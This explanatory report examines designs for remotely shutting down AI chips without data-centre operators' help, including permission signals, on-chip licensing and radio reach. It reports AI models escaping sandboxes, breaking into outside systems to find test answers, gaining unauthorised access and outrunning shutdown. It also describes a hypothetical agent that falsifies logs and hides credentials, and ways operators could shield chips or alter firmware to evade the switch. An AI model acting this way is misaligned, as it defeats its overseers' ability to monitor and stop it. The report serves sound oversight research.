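# A broadcast kill switch for AI chips that works without data-centre operators

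## Why a shutdown signal that bypasses data-centre staff is wanted

A broadcast kill switch for AI chips would turn them off remotely, by radio or satellite, without help from anyone at the site. An AI chip is a graphics processing unit (GPU) or a similar accelerator, a processor that does many simple calculations at once. Training a large AI model takes many thousands of these chips, and running the finished model takes fewer. Companies keep them in data centres, buildings with their own cooling, network links and power supply. A data centre's operator is the company and staff who run it and control its power, network and machines. Today, anyone who wants to stop the chips in a data centre has to persuade or compel the operator, or cut off something the building draws from outside.

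A broadcast is a one-way transmission that any number of receivers can pick up without replying. GPS satellites, for example, broadcast timing signals that phones use to work out their positions. The phones transmit nothing back, so extra phones put no extra load on the satellites. Broadcasting is attractive for a shutdown signal because one transmission could reach every chip within range that has a receiver. However, while phone owners want the GPS signal to arrive, a data-centre operator may not want the shutdown signal to arrive, and the operator controls the building that houses the receiver.

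Such a switch would have five parts. An authority, perhaps a government agency or an international body, decides that chips must stop. A transmitter, on a satellite or a mast, sends the message. The channel is the radio waves' path to the chip, including any walls, racks and metal casings in between. A receiver near the chip picks up the message and checks it. A circuit then halts the chip, and is built in so that the chip cannot work without it. The switch fails if any part fails. If each part worked 95% of the time, and failures were independent, all five would work together about 77% of the time. Nobody appears to have published a complete design for such a switch, or a test of one, so the evidence on each part comes from related fields.

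The receiver has to check the message because anyone with a suitable transmitter could send a false one. The usual tool is a digital signature. The authority uses a secret key, which is a long number, to compute a short signature from the message, and sends the two together. Each chip stores a matching public key that can check signatures but cannot make them, so a thief who extracts it from a chip still cannot forge an order. A signature does not protect against replay, which means recording a genuine message and sending it again later. If the authority once sent a real stop order as a drill, a recording of it would still carry a valid signature a year later. The message therefore also needs a date or a counter, and the chip needs a way to tell that the date is current.

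### How a shutdown order travels today

The present debate started with an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. It ran the tests in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet, and had disabled some of the models' safeguards. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models got round the isolation controls and broke into the company's own research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to the test (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible, and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that the model was its own. Within days, two members of the US Congress had introduced a bill on AI shutdown (Stan,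 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*). Anthropic, a rival company, then reviewed its own tests and found three cases since April in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies, according to an article from the Office of Rep. Lieu, one of the bill's two sponsors.

A broadcast switch would have added little in July, because OpenAI controlled the computers running its models and had strong reasons to stop them. The argument for bypassing the operator applies when the people who control the computers are not the ones who want them shut down.

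An order to stop an AI system usually has to pass through several people. *AI Kill Switches* (November 2026), a briefing by Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and three co-authors from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts kill switches by the level at which they act, from chips and buildings up to software and network connections. Every level has at least one "intervention owner", someone who has technical control of the switch and can carry out the order. This owner need not be the company that developed the AI. An official who wants a model stopped may have to reach the developer's managers, who then instruct their engineers. If the chips belong to a cloud provider, the order has to go on to that second company, and to a third if the cloud provider rents its floor space.

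Feldgoise and colleagues write that anyone issuing such an order needs to know where the incident is coming from, which mechanism would end it with the least disruption, who owns that mechanism and how to contact them, and how to verify afterwards that it worked. A broadcast switch would make the question of ownership much easier, because whoever holds the transmitter and the secret key would be the only owner, known in advance, instead of there being a different set of owners for every building. Verification would be harder if the receivers cannot send a reply, because the authority would need some other sign that the chips had stopped, such as a drop in the site's power use.

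### Six steps and the ways they fail

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, gives the most detailed account of what happens when the normal shutdown chain breaks. It arranges the possible responses to an out-of-control AI system in six levels. Cutting the electricity comes last because it is the least precise and most expensive.

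| Rung | Action | Who has to act | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer, or the company deploying the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect from the network voluntarily and cancel credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The system holds passwords, tokens or accounts that no person knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines outside the developer's control |
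| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised; a court order could help, but slowly |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Network carriers, internet exchanges, owners of shared data centres | Many private parties must act, and one missed path spoils the result; the legal powers are a poor fit, untested, or both |
| 6 | Disconnect from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the building running, or the system uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

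A broadcast switch is meant mainly for cases in which the operator will not or cannot shut the facility down. An unwilling operator may fear lost revenue or a lawsuit, while a compromised one may want to obey but find that the AI system has taken over the computers needed to carry out the order. The next two steps on the ladder avoid the operator only in part. Forced disconnection moves the problem to a larger number of companies. Cutting the grid supply needs nobody inside the building, but data centres have batteries and generators to keep them running through a power failure. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which on-site backup power did this after data centres lost their grid connection. They conclude that grid disconnection is at best a weak backstop, and that if the firms do not act voluntarily, the realistic way to get a shutdown is through the courts. No federal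 or state authority in the US can currently cut the power both quickly and lawfully.

In the paper's example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading AI model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into the systems of a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts collecting payments disguised as consulting fees. It creates new credentials under the firm's own billing account, so no full list of its access exists. It also feeds the firm falsified logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The original developer cannot help because its licence gives it no control over the adapted agent or the hardware.

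In a case like that the chips are in a known building, and a signal that reached them directly would let the authorities act without persuading the firm and the landlord, though they would still have to discover the problem. Colgan and colleagues list four ways in which the upper rungs can fail together: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the system has turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or nobody can agree quickly enough that control has been lost. They add that a capable system could cause all four on purpose, by deceiving or pressuring the people who would otherwise order the shutdown. A broadcast switch deals fairly well with the first three but does nothing about the fourth, and it makes the authority, rather than the company, the target of any deception.

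Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could host a runaway system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites that could have produced it. A signal broadcast to every chip in a region works even if nobody knows which building the system is in, although it also stops everyone else's chips there. Colgan and colleagues warn that some agents seem able to move quickly to almost any device, and that pulling the plug is unlikely to work on an agent that can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order. Because the broadcast stops only chips with receivers, such an agent could continue on older chips and ordinary computers if they were powerful enough to run it.

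### A fast switch that its owner controls

Shutdown can be very quick when the owner is willing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's safeguards, including a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The company had introduced the system nine days earlier in *Control Room*.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), describes how Control Room works. Monitoring software examines the models' reasoning and actions, and when it finds something that has to stop, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time that job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and rejects the request if Control Room has marked the job as terminated. The delay of up to 35 seconds arises because the software keeps a temporary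 copy of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to remove it. If Control Room breaks down, is switched off or is tampered with, the software rejects all such requests until the service is back. The system covers all of OpenAI's research jobs on its most advanced models, while the company's public services have separate arrangements.

Two features of Control Room would carry over to a chip switch. It stops a single job while leaving the rest running, and a failure of the switch also causes a stop, so an attacker gains nothing by disabling it. But the check runs in OpenAI's software on computers that OpenAI controls. An owner who did not want to stop could remove the check, and a stolen copy of a model running on someone else's chips would not be subject to it. To work against an unwilling owner, the check would have to be built into the hardware, where the owner could not remove it.

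In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (September 2026), Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests that each data-centre chip could contain a circuit that needs a regular message from the authorities: "Every minute, some message must come in." Without the message, the chip would not operate. The alternative is a chip that runs until it receives a message to stop. In the same article, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, calls a cutoff switch at a single site "probably technically trivial", since someone can unplug a cable, but he considers a global cutoff almost impossible.

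### Options that need no operator

Vermeer had reached that view after studying what a government could do about a rogue AI that had already spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers a far worse emergency than Colgan and colleagues do, in which the system is likely to cause a catastrophe soon and there is no single building to switch off. It looks only at measures that might have global reach and that the United States could take alone and at short notice. That rules out cutting the power to particular data centres and leaves three candidates.

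One is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. The United States would detonate nuclear warheads high above the Earth, and the burst of radiation would induce damaging voltages in electronics below. At the benchmark peak field of 50,000 volts per metre, a conductor one centimetre long would pick up 500 volts, which can be enough to destroy small components. But the pulse might not destroy chips in a data centre, and nobody could find out for certain without setting one off. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field about tenfold, and Vermeer thinks that the materials and design of large computing facilities may protect them especially well.

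Each detonation would produce a field above three-quarters of the peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take some 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's land, about 15 million square kilometres, would take around 150, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover. The detonations would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers. The pulse might also do more harm to people, who need the electricity grid, than to the AI. Vermeer concludes that the option is highly unattractive in all but the most extreme circumstances and may not be viable even then. He would prefer the authorities to cut the target's power if they can identify it.

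A global internet shutdown would aim to stop the system from copying itself and from coordinating its copies. Vermeer describes three methods:

- Governments could make the largest network companies withdraw the routes that tell traffic where to go. This would need control of nearly all of those companies at once, and most of them are probably outside the United States.
- They could take down the 13 root servers of the domain name system, which turns names into numerical addresses. Of the 12 organisations that run these servers, nine have their headquarters in the United States, so Vermeer thinks this may be the most tractable of the three. But stored copies would keep most lookups going for about a day, and an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly.
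- They could physically disconnect the exchange points where networks meet. There are more than 1,500 by one count, along with over 600 active or planned undersea cables and a great many private links. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would disrupt most traffic without ending it.

Vermeer rates the first two as possibly feasible, at least for a time, and the third as probably infeasible. All three would disrupt industry, finance and public safety. At best they would contain the system, which would keep running on the chips it already had. An internet shutdown also depends on the people who run networks, even though it bypasses those who run data centres.

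The remaining candidate is specialised AI sent against the rogue system, in one of two forms. What Vermeer calls "digital vermin" would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer" AI would look for the rogue system and delete it. Hunter/killer AI would have one clear advantage, because its makers could give it whole data centres while the rogue system had to scavenge for computing power. But it would have to be capable enough to win and constrained enough to stay under human control, and Vermeer doubts that it could be both. Digital vermin could have a built-in kill switch, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it. He judges these tools more likely to be effective than the other options, but highly speculative and dangerous in their own right.

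None of this gives a government a dependable tool, and Vermeer lists hardware-based options among the subjects for further work. A broadcast switch is one such option, and in principle it has advantages over a pulse. A pulse has to arrive with enough energy to wreck a circuit, but a message only has to be readable, because the chip stops itself. The effects would be limited to the chips and whatever depended on them, and the authority could reverse the shutdown. However, the switch works only on chips whose makers fitted a receiver and a halting circuit before the crisis, while a pulse, if it works at all, works on unprepared equipment. The switch therefore fails Vermeer's test of a measure that one country could take at short notice, unless years of preparation have come first.

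### Someone still has to notice and decide

A kill switch, in software or in a chip, is triggered only after a person or a program concludes that something has gone wrong, and that can take time. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (September 2026) describes OpenAI's revised procedure, in which an AI monitor alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its models broke into Hugging Face. A faster switch would not have helped in that incident until somebody noticed the problem.

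Monitors also miss attacks. Anthropic tested its monitoring with 40 simulated attacks for a risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6. Axios reports that half of the attacks went undetected in all ten trials, and that the monitoring caught only eight every time.

On 20 September 2026, a research model at OpenAI found a gap in the filtering meant to keep it off the internet, and the automatic shutdown then failed, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* and Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reported. The monitoring raised the alarm within 15 minutes, but the model ran for another two and a half hours. A dependable way to halt the chips would have prevented most of that delay, though it need not have been a broadcast, since OpenAI was trying to stop its own model on its own machines.

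Even after detection, people would have to judge when a shutdown is warranted, possibly before they have all the facts, Nitzberg told Hall. Vermeer thinks that companies have poor incentives to use a kill switch, even where building one is easy, because stopping a system loses them money and lets competitors gain ground. This is a reason to give the decision to someone outside the company, who would not suffer those losses. But an outside authority with a broadcast switch would have its own reason to hesitate, because a mistaken shutdown would affect many more people. When OpenAI's staff pause a job on a suspicion that turns out to be wrong, the company loses some research time. If the authority wrongly stops every AI chip in a region, it interrupts the work of every company and public service that relies on them. The authority would reasonably want stronger evidence before sending the signal,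 and the rogue system would keep running while it gathered that evidence.

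## Published designs: sending a stop signal or withholding permission to run

Any remote switch needs a rule for what a chip does when no message arrives. The circuit Nitzberg suggested uses a permission design, in which the chip halts unless messages keep coming. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go. The alternative is a stop-signal design, in which the chip runs until a stop signal arrives. A broadcast version of the permission design would use a permission signal, a signed message, identical for every chip, that lets them all run for, say, another week. To stop the chips, the authority would withhold the next signal.

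Either design can fail through a missed shutdown, in which a chip runs when it should have stopped, or a false shutdown, in which a chip stops when it should have run.

| Event | Stop-signal design | Permission design |
|---|---|---|
| The message arrives | The chip halts, as intended | The chip runs for another period, as intended |
| Something blocks the message | The chip keeps running: missed shutdown | The chip halts when its period ends: false shutdown |
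| Someone forges the message | The chip halts: false shutdown | The chip keeps running after the authority has withheld permission: missed shutdown |
| The authority loses its transmitter | Nobody can stop the chips: missed shutdown, if a stop is needed | Every chip halts when its period ends: false shutdown |

An operator that wants to keep its chips running has reason to block a stop signal. Under a permission design, blocking the signal would halt its own chips, so it has reason to put an antenna on the roof and repair it quickly. Those who gain from blocking permissions are outsiders, such as a competitor or a hostile state that wants to shut down someone else's data centre. Outsiders might also forge a stop signal. Under a permission design, the operator might forge permissions, and it has physical access to the chips and plenty of time to look for weaknesses.

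### Thousands of small switches on one chip

In the most detailed circuit design, a chip needs permission to run. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, rejects stop signals because "there is not a reliable way to send an 'off' signal" to chips that are shielded, offline and in unknown places. He is thinking largely of stolen and diverted chips. The sender of a broadcast wouldn't need to know where the chips are, but shielding would still block the signal, and an operator can add shielding at will.

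Petrie would scatter thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks, across each chip. Every block performs some simple task that the chip cannot do without, such as adding numbers, or routing data left or right according to the first bit of its address. The block does this only while it has some usage allowance left. The process has six steps:

1. When the chip powers on, each block's usage allowance is zero, so the block does no work.
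2. The block generates a nonce, a random number for use only once. The chip collects the nonces from its blocks and sends them to the authority, probably by way of the chip's owner.
3. If the authority approves, it uses its secret key to make a licence for each nonce, an authorisation that is valid for that nonce and no other.
4. The block receives its licence and checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit.
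5. If the signature is genuine, the usage allowance goes up by a set amount.
6. The allowance falls by one with every operation that the block performs. At zero the block stops working, and the chip's calculations go wrong until a new licence arrives.

The nonce prevents replay, because an old licence does not match a new nonce. Each nonce is 128 bits long, and Petrie estimates the chance that one matches an earlier licensed nonce at about one in 10<sup>25</sup>. Resetting the allowance at power-on also means that if a thief unplugs a chip and ships it elsewhere, the chip will not start again without a fresh licence.

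Each block has about 40,000 transistors, most of them in the circuit that checks signatures, which needs roughly 9,000 logic gates. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an NVIDIA H100, the AI chip that Petrie uses for comparison. Having so many blocks makes tampering harder, because an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits around them. A voltage spike or laser pulse can sometimes make a chip skip a check, but these methods are unreliable, and the attacker would need them to work thousands of times on every chip. Petrie mainly considers a secret project with a $1 billion budget that wants to unlock 10,000 chips or more. He treats a state that openly attacks its own chips as a harder case.

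Nobody has yet shown that the blocks work in silicon. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 mechanisms for controlling AI hardware and classified off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Petrie warns that faulty blocks could stop legitimate work, and that fitting thousands of them into a chip could complicate its physical layout.

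In Petrie's scheme, every block has to send out a nonce and get its own licence in reply, so the scheme is not a broadcast. A nonce takes up 16 bytes, so a chip with 1,000 blocks would send out 16 kB, which roughly fits Petrie's estimate of 10 kB per chip. A chip with 10,000 blocks would send out 160 kB. He notes that even 10 kB may worry the owners of air-gapped data centres, which have no connection to outside networks, because outgoing data could be used to smuggle out secrets. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips, each with 1,000 blocks that need two licences a day, so the authority would have to issue 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 every second. A radio transmitter could send the licences, but the chips would still need some other way to send their nonces. Petrie mentions satellite links as an emergency route for both if the ordinary network fails.

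The rest of the block would suit a broadcast switch well. It could still check the signature on a permission signal, add to its allowance and cut off its task when the allowance reached zero, provided the chip could reject recordings of old signals without a nonce.

### One message for every chip

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a design much closer to a broadcast in *d/acc* (2025). Industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that lets the hardware keep running only if it receives a signature each week from each of three major international bodies. Any one of them could therefore stop the hardware by declining to sign. The signatures would not be tied to a particular device, so the bodies could not authorise one machine without authorising all the others.

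Buterin wants this as a last resort in case ordinary legal liability proves too weak. The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He sees the all-or-nothing rule as an advantage because it would make it hard for governments to exempt their own armed forces. The scheme would exclude consumer computers, and he expects the nuisance of going online every week to discourage anyone from extending it to them.

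As that remark suggests, Buterin has an internet connection in mind, not radio. But the hardware only has to receive the signatures, so a radio transmitter could deliver them equally well. Petrie's blocks use elliptic-curve signatures, a common type of which takes up 64 bytes. Three of that type and a date would fit into about 200 bytes, and that one message would serve every chip in the world for a week.

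With one permission signal for all chips, the authority cannot single anyone out. Colgan and colleagues gave the example of a hacking agent that runs on rented chips in a shared data centre. Buterin's signatories could stop the agent only by stopping everyone's chips. With individual licences, the authority could refuse to renew those for the chips in that building and leave the rest running. A compromise might be to divide the chips into groups with separate keys. Petrie suggests different keys for different batches of chips, so that a stolen key unlocks only one batch. The authority could also send each batch its own permission signal. However, chips from one batch may end up in many buildings, so stopping a batch would not be the same as stopping a site.

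### Licences that need no reply

Other published schemes lie between these two proposals. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) develops a simpler version of "offline licensing", an idea from two earlier reports. This version would run in the chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware, so owners could add it to some existing chips with an update.

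A licence in this scheme is a small signed file containing one chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. Petrie's example allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which would last a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second about 6.8 days. The chip accepts the file if the identity number is its own, the licence number is higher than any it has used before, the allowance is reasonable, and the signature is genuine. It then records the licence number in memory that an attacker cannot easily alter, and starts counting down the allowance.

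That record replaces the nonce. The chip rejects any licence number it has already passed, so the authority can issue the next licence without receiving a fresh request. The authority only has to learn the chip's identity number once. A chip without suitable memory must send out a random number and wait for an answer, as in Petrie's later design.

Petrie expects the files to reach owners through channels such as the chip makers' existing servers. A radio transmitter could also send them one after another, and each chip would pick out its own. If each licence took up 100 bytes, a million chips would need 100 megabytes a week, or only about 1,300 bits per second. The authority could then withhold licences from the chips in a single building, which Buterin's identical signatures do not allow. But it would need an up-to-date list of which chips are where, and a chip that missed its file would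 have to wait for the transmitter to repeat it.

The memory also limits how many licences a chip can use. Petrie thinks that the most secure kind may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits. If every licence used up one bit and a chip had 100 to spare, each licence would have to last at least 18 days to cover a working life of five years, and longer licences make stops slower. Owners could delay a stop further by stockpiling licences and using them after the authority had stopped issuing new ones. Petrie's remedy is to have each chip prove that it has used its old licences before the authority grants more, but a purely one-way system could not do this because the chip has to send the proof back.

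*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists alternatives to clock cycles for measuring a chip's allowance, including elapsed time, energy use and the amount of data moved to memory. A limit on elapsed time would stop a chip after, say, a week, whether or not anybody had used it. A limit on cycles is easier to enforce because the chip needs no trustworthy clock, but a chip that is idle half the time would take two weeks to use up a week's allowance.

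*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes offline licensing as a "controllable pause button" that also works on air-gapped chips. The paper rates it as easy to introduce but low in tamper resistance when it runs in firmware. This is a serious weakness in a switch meant for unwilling operators, because an operator who manages to load altered firmware could get around the switch without interfering with any signal.

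### A supervisor beside the chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would offer stronger protection. A second, smaller processor sits beside the AI chip, monitors what it does and can stop it. Both are inside an enclosure that detects tampering and may respond by permanently disabling the chip. The supervising processor is programmable, so its owners could in principle set it to accept individual licences, a permission signal or both.

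*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), the three-page memo that first outlined the idea, comes closer to a broadcast permission signal than anything else in these designs. It includes compliance firmware "renewed with periodic broadcast updates" that several parties would sign together. It also mentions a tamper-protected clock and, as an option, satellite signals by which a chip could establish its location. The memo gives no details of the broadcast, and the word may mean only that everyone would receive the same update. Under one of its suggestions, a false shutdown could destroy the chip. The enclosure might contain a small incendiary charge that a powered circuit holds back, so that cutting the power sets it off. This would defeat a thief who removed the battery, but an accidental battery failure would also set off the charge.

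*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes renewal in more detail. In its scheme, the supervising processor stops the chip if it has run too long without a new licence. Each licence also states the oldest version of the rules that the chip may use, so an owner who ignores an update loses permission to run. Licences can arrive by any channel. For owners who fear leaks, Petrie and Aarne suggest data diodes, which let data through in one direction only. A radio receiver with no transmitter is also one-way, so a permission signal could suit an air-gapped site better than Petrie's security blocks would.

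*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that renewing chips individually would let the authority cut off chips it learns malicious people have obtained, while still renewing the rest. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the authority is the "compute provider", the company that supplies the computing power, and chips would need its periodic authorisation. If that company also operates the data centre, this requirement gives an outside body no new power over the operator.

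According to Ansari, the flexHEG enclosure is easier to harden physically than Petrie's blocks, which lie exposed across the chip without a single protective boundary. But Petrie's blocks are redundant, whereas an attacker has to defeat only one processor in flexHEG. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* puts the research needed for flexHEG at several years, compared with less than a year for firmware licensing.

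The case for radio is weaker under a permission design, because licences can arrive by any channel. A stop signal needs a path into the building that the operator does not control, whereas a permission design stops chips by withholding a message, which leaves the operator nothing to block. The authority could publish its weekly signatures on the internet, and staff could carry them into the building on a memory stick. If they did not, their chips would stop. Radio would still let chips at remote or disconnected sites renew their licences without anyone's help, and it would keep data centres running if the internet failed.

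### How long a stop takes

Withholding permission is slow because chips keep running until their current permission expires. They stop almost at once if the authority decides just before the next signal is due, but if it decides just after sending one, the delay is the full period between signals. The average delay is half that period if an emergency is equally likely at any time. With weekly signals, the longest delay is seven days and the average is 3.5 days.

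Shorter periods stop the chip sooner but create more chances for a false shutdown. The table assumes that one signal in 1,000 fails to arrive and that the chip halts each time.

| Time between permission signals | Average delay | Longest delay | False shutdowns per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 3.5 days | 7 days | 0.05 |
| One day | 12 hours | 24 hours | 0.4 |
| One hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 9 |
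| One minute | 30 seconds | 1 minute | 526 |

A message every minute, as Nitzberg suggested, would stop chips about as fast as OpenAI's Control Room can stop a job, but missed messages would interrupt the chips more than once a day. If chips resumed as soon as the next message arrived, they would lose just under nine hours a year in total, whatever the interval between messages. But many short interruptions can be worse than one long one, because a large training job may have to reload its saved state each time. Such jobs also depend on many chips at once. If 10,000 chips each had a separate receiver and the receivers failed independently, about ten chips would drop out at every renewal.

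In practice, an authority would repeat each weekly message, perhaps every few minutes, so that chips had many chances to receive it. This helps only if the repeats start before the old permission runs out. If the authority publishes each week's permission a day early, a site can lose reception for a whole day without harm. But if the authority decides to stop the chips just after publishing, they still have permission for another eight days. The delay between the decision and the shutdown then ranges from one to eight days, with an average of 4.5.

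If the authority issues permissions at intervals of *P* and publishes each one *L* in advance, a site can survive any loss of reception shorter than *L*. After a decision to stop, the chip keeps running for between *L* and *L* + *P*, or *L* + *P*/2 on average. Sending permissions more often reduces *P* but not *L*, so with hourly permissions published a day ahead, the average delay is still 24.5 hours. The chip cannot distinguish a withheld permission from a lost one, so each extra hour of protection against a broken antenna also lets the chip run an hour longer after a decision to stop.

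The published schemes mostly favour keeping chips running. Petrie recommends licences that last long enough, for example several days, for people to restore communication by other routes. Petrie and Aarne point out that if devices need a new licence every three months, an operator could ignore a rule change for that long. They want shorter periods but recognise that frequent renewal burdens operators. An automatic broadcast would reduce that burden, which is probably the best argument for adding radio to a design that requires permission to run.

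It would also make everyone depend on the same transmitter. If the authority lost it, all the chips would halt within one period unless a spare took over or the message reached them another way. Losing the secret key would be worse. Petrie warns that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the keys would permanently disable the chips, and he advises keeping encrypted backups in several places. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) names collateral damage and a single point of failure as the drawbacks of full-chip shutdown, and argues for slowing chips down by degrees. Milder limits would make false shutdowns less harmful and so allow shorter periods. A RAND report that Ansari cites describes chips that drop to 1% of their performance when a licence expires, although for most work that is little better than a halt.

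### Adding a fast stop signal

None of the designs above combines a permission signal with a stop signal, though this is an obvious way to try to avoid the trade-off. In a combined design, chips would run on weekly permissions but would also halt within a minute of receiving a valid stop signal. A few hours of bad reception would do no harm. In an emergency, the authority would send the stop signal and withhold further permissions.

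The stop signal works when operators do not interfere with it. Some operators would gladly stop but cannot be reached in time, and others, like the firm in the example from Colgan and colleagues, do not know that anything is wrong. Even if a rogue agent controlled the building's computers, it would still need someone to cut a cable or put up a metal screen to block the signal.

An operator who does interfere can defeat the stop signal. The weekly permission is a short public file, so the operator could shield the chips completely and pass in only that file by cable. The chips would then run until the current permission expired, up to seven days after the decision to stop them.

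Encrypting both kinds of message so that only the chip could tell them apart would not solve this problem. The operator could let in one message and then block everything until the chips were about to halt. If that message was a permission, the chips would run for the full week. More generally, if a chip can run for some time without receiving a message, an operator who blocks all messages at the right moment can keep it running for that long after a decision to stop it. The only remedy is to shorten that period, which brings back the false shutdowns.

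The stop signal still burdens such an operator, who must shield the chips in advance and keep them shielded because the signal can come without warning. Inspectors could look for shielding and disconnected antennas during random inspections, which Buterin suggests for verifying his own scheme.

If, for example, nine-tenths of chips received the stop signal within a minute and the other tenth ran until their weekly permission expired, the average delay would fall from 3.5 days to about eight hours. That average would be a poor guide to safety, because the remaining tenth would include chips run by the operators most determined to continue. The permission period would have to be short enough to stop those chips in time, however quickly the others stopped.

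The extra signal also creates a risk that a permission-only design avoids. A thief who stole the key for stop signals could halt every chip in range at once, whereas a thief with the key for permissions could only keep chips running against the authority's wishes. The authority would therefore need a separate key for each purpose and a quick way to cancel a false stop. If the next valid permission restarted the chips, one forged stop signal would halt them for at most a week, but the thief could send another as soon as they restarted. To end the attack, the authority would have to make the chips reject the stolen key.

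## Whether a radio signal can reach a chip inside a data centre

A stop signal has to pass through the roof or walls of the data centre, the cabinet that holds the servers, and the server's metal case. Each obstacle weakens the signal, and below a certain strength the receiver cannot pick it out from the random electrical noise in its own circuits. Engineers use a link budget, which adds up the gains and losses along the signal's path, to estimate whether enough of the signal will reach the receiver.

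They do the sum in decibels (dB). A decibel figure is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between two powers, so 10 dB is a factor of ten, 20 dB a factor of 100 and 30 dB a factor of 1,000. The logarithm turns multiplication into addition. If a wall lets through a hundredth of the power and a cabinet behind it lets through a tenth of the rest, the total loss is 20 + 10 = 30 dB. For actual powers, engineers use dBm, which means decibels relative to one milliwatt. A 40-watt transmitter has a power of 46 dBm, and a signal of −100 dBm is a ten-billionth of a milliwatt. The budget is then:

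power received = power transmitted + antenna gains − losses

Subtracting the weakest signal the receiver can use from the result gives the margin, or the shortfall if the difference is negative.

### A budget for GPS

*IS-GPS-200N*, the US government's technical specification for GPS signals, sets a minimum strength at the ground of −128.5 dBm (about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ watts) for the main civilian signal. This assumes an ageing satellite low in the sky and a poorly oriented antenna, so the signal is usually a few decibels stronger. But the minimum applies only to a user with "RF visibility" to the satellite, meaning a clear radio path.

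For the building, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates radio use, publishes a formula based on measurements in many countries' buildings. ITU's *Prediction of building entry loss* (2023) divides buildings into two classes. "Thermally efficient" ones have features such as metal-coated windows, foil-backed panels or thick reinforced concrete, and they block far more radio than "traditional" ones. The loss also depends on the angle at which the signal arrives. At the GPS frequency of 1.575 gigahertz (GHz), the formula gives these median losses:

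| Height of the satellite in the sky | Traditional building | Thermally efficient building |
|---|---|---|
| On the horizon | 15 dB | 31 dB |
| 45 degrees up | 23 dB | 38 dB |
| Directly overhead | 33 dB | 47 dB |

Losses vary widely around these medians. With the satellite 45 degrees above the horizon, the signal loses less than 21 dB at a tenth of positions in thermally efficient buildings and more than 56 dB at another tenth. The formula is also not meant to predict the loss at a particular site, and data centres are unusual buildings, often with few windows and metal-clad walls. Vermeer estimates that a windowless building with metal siding weakens an electromagnetic pulse tenfold. His estimate is for field strength, and power varies with the square of field strength, so this is a loss of 20 dB. But much of a pulse's energy is at lower frequencies than GPS, so his figure is only loosely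 comparable with the formula's.

The signal must then get through the cabinet. In *Evaluation of the Shielding Characteristics of a Commercial 19-inch Rack-Based Cabinet*, Chen et al. (2007) tested a working cabinet that was not designed as a high-performance shield and found that it provided about 5 to 10 dB of shielding. They measured radio noise leaving the cabinet, but the loss should be similar for a signal coming in. Cables carried much of the noise out, so they might also carry some of a wanted signal in.

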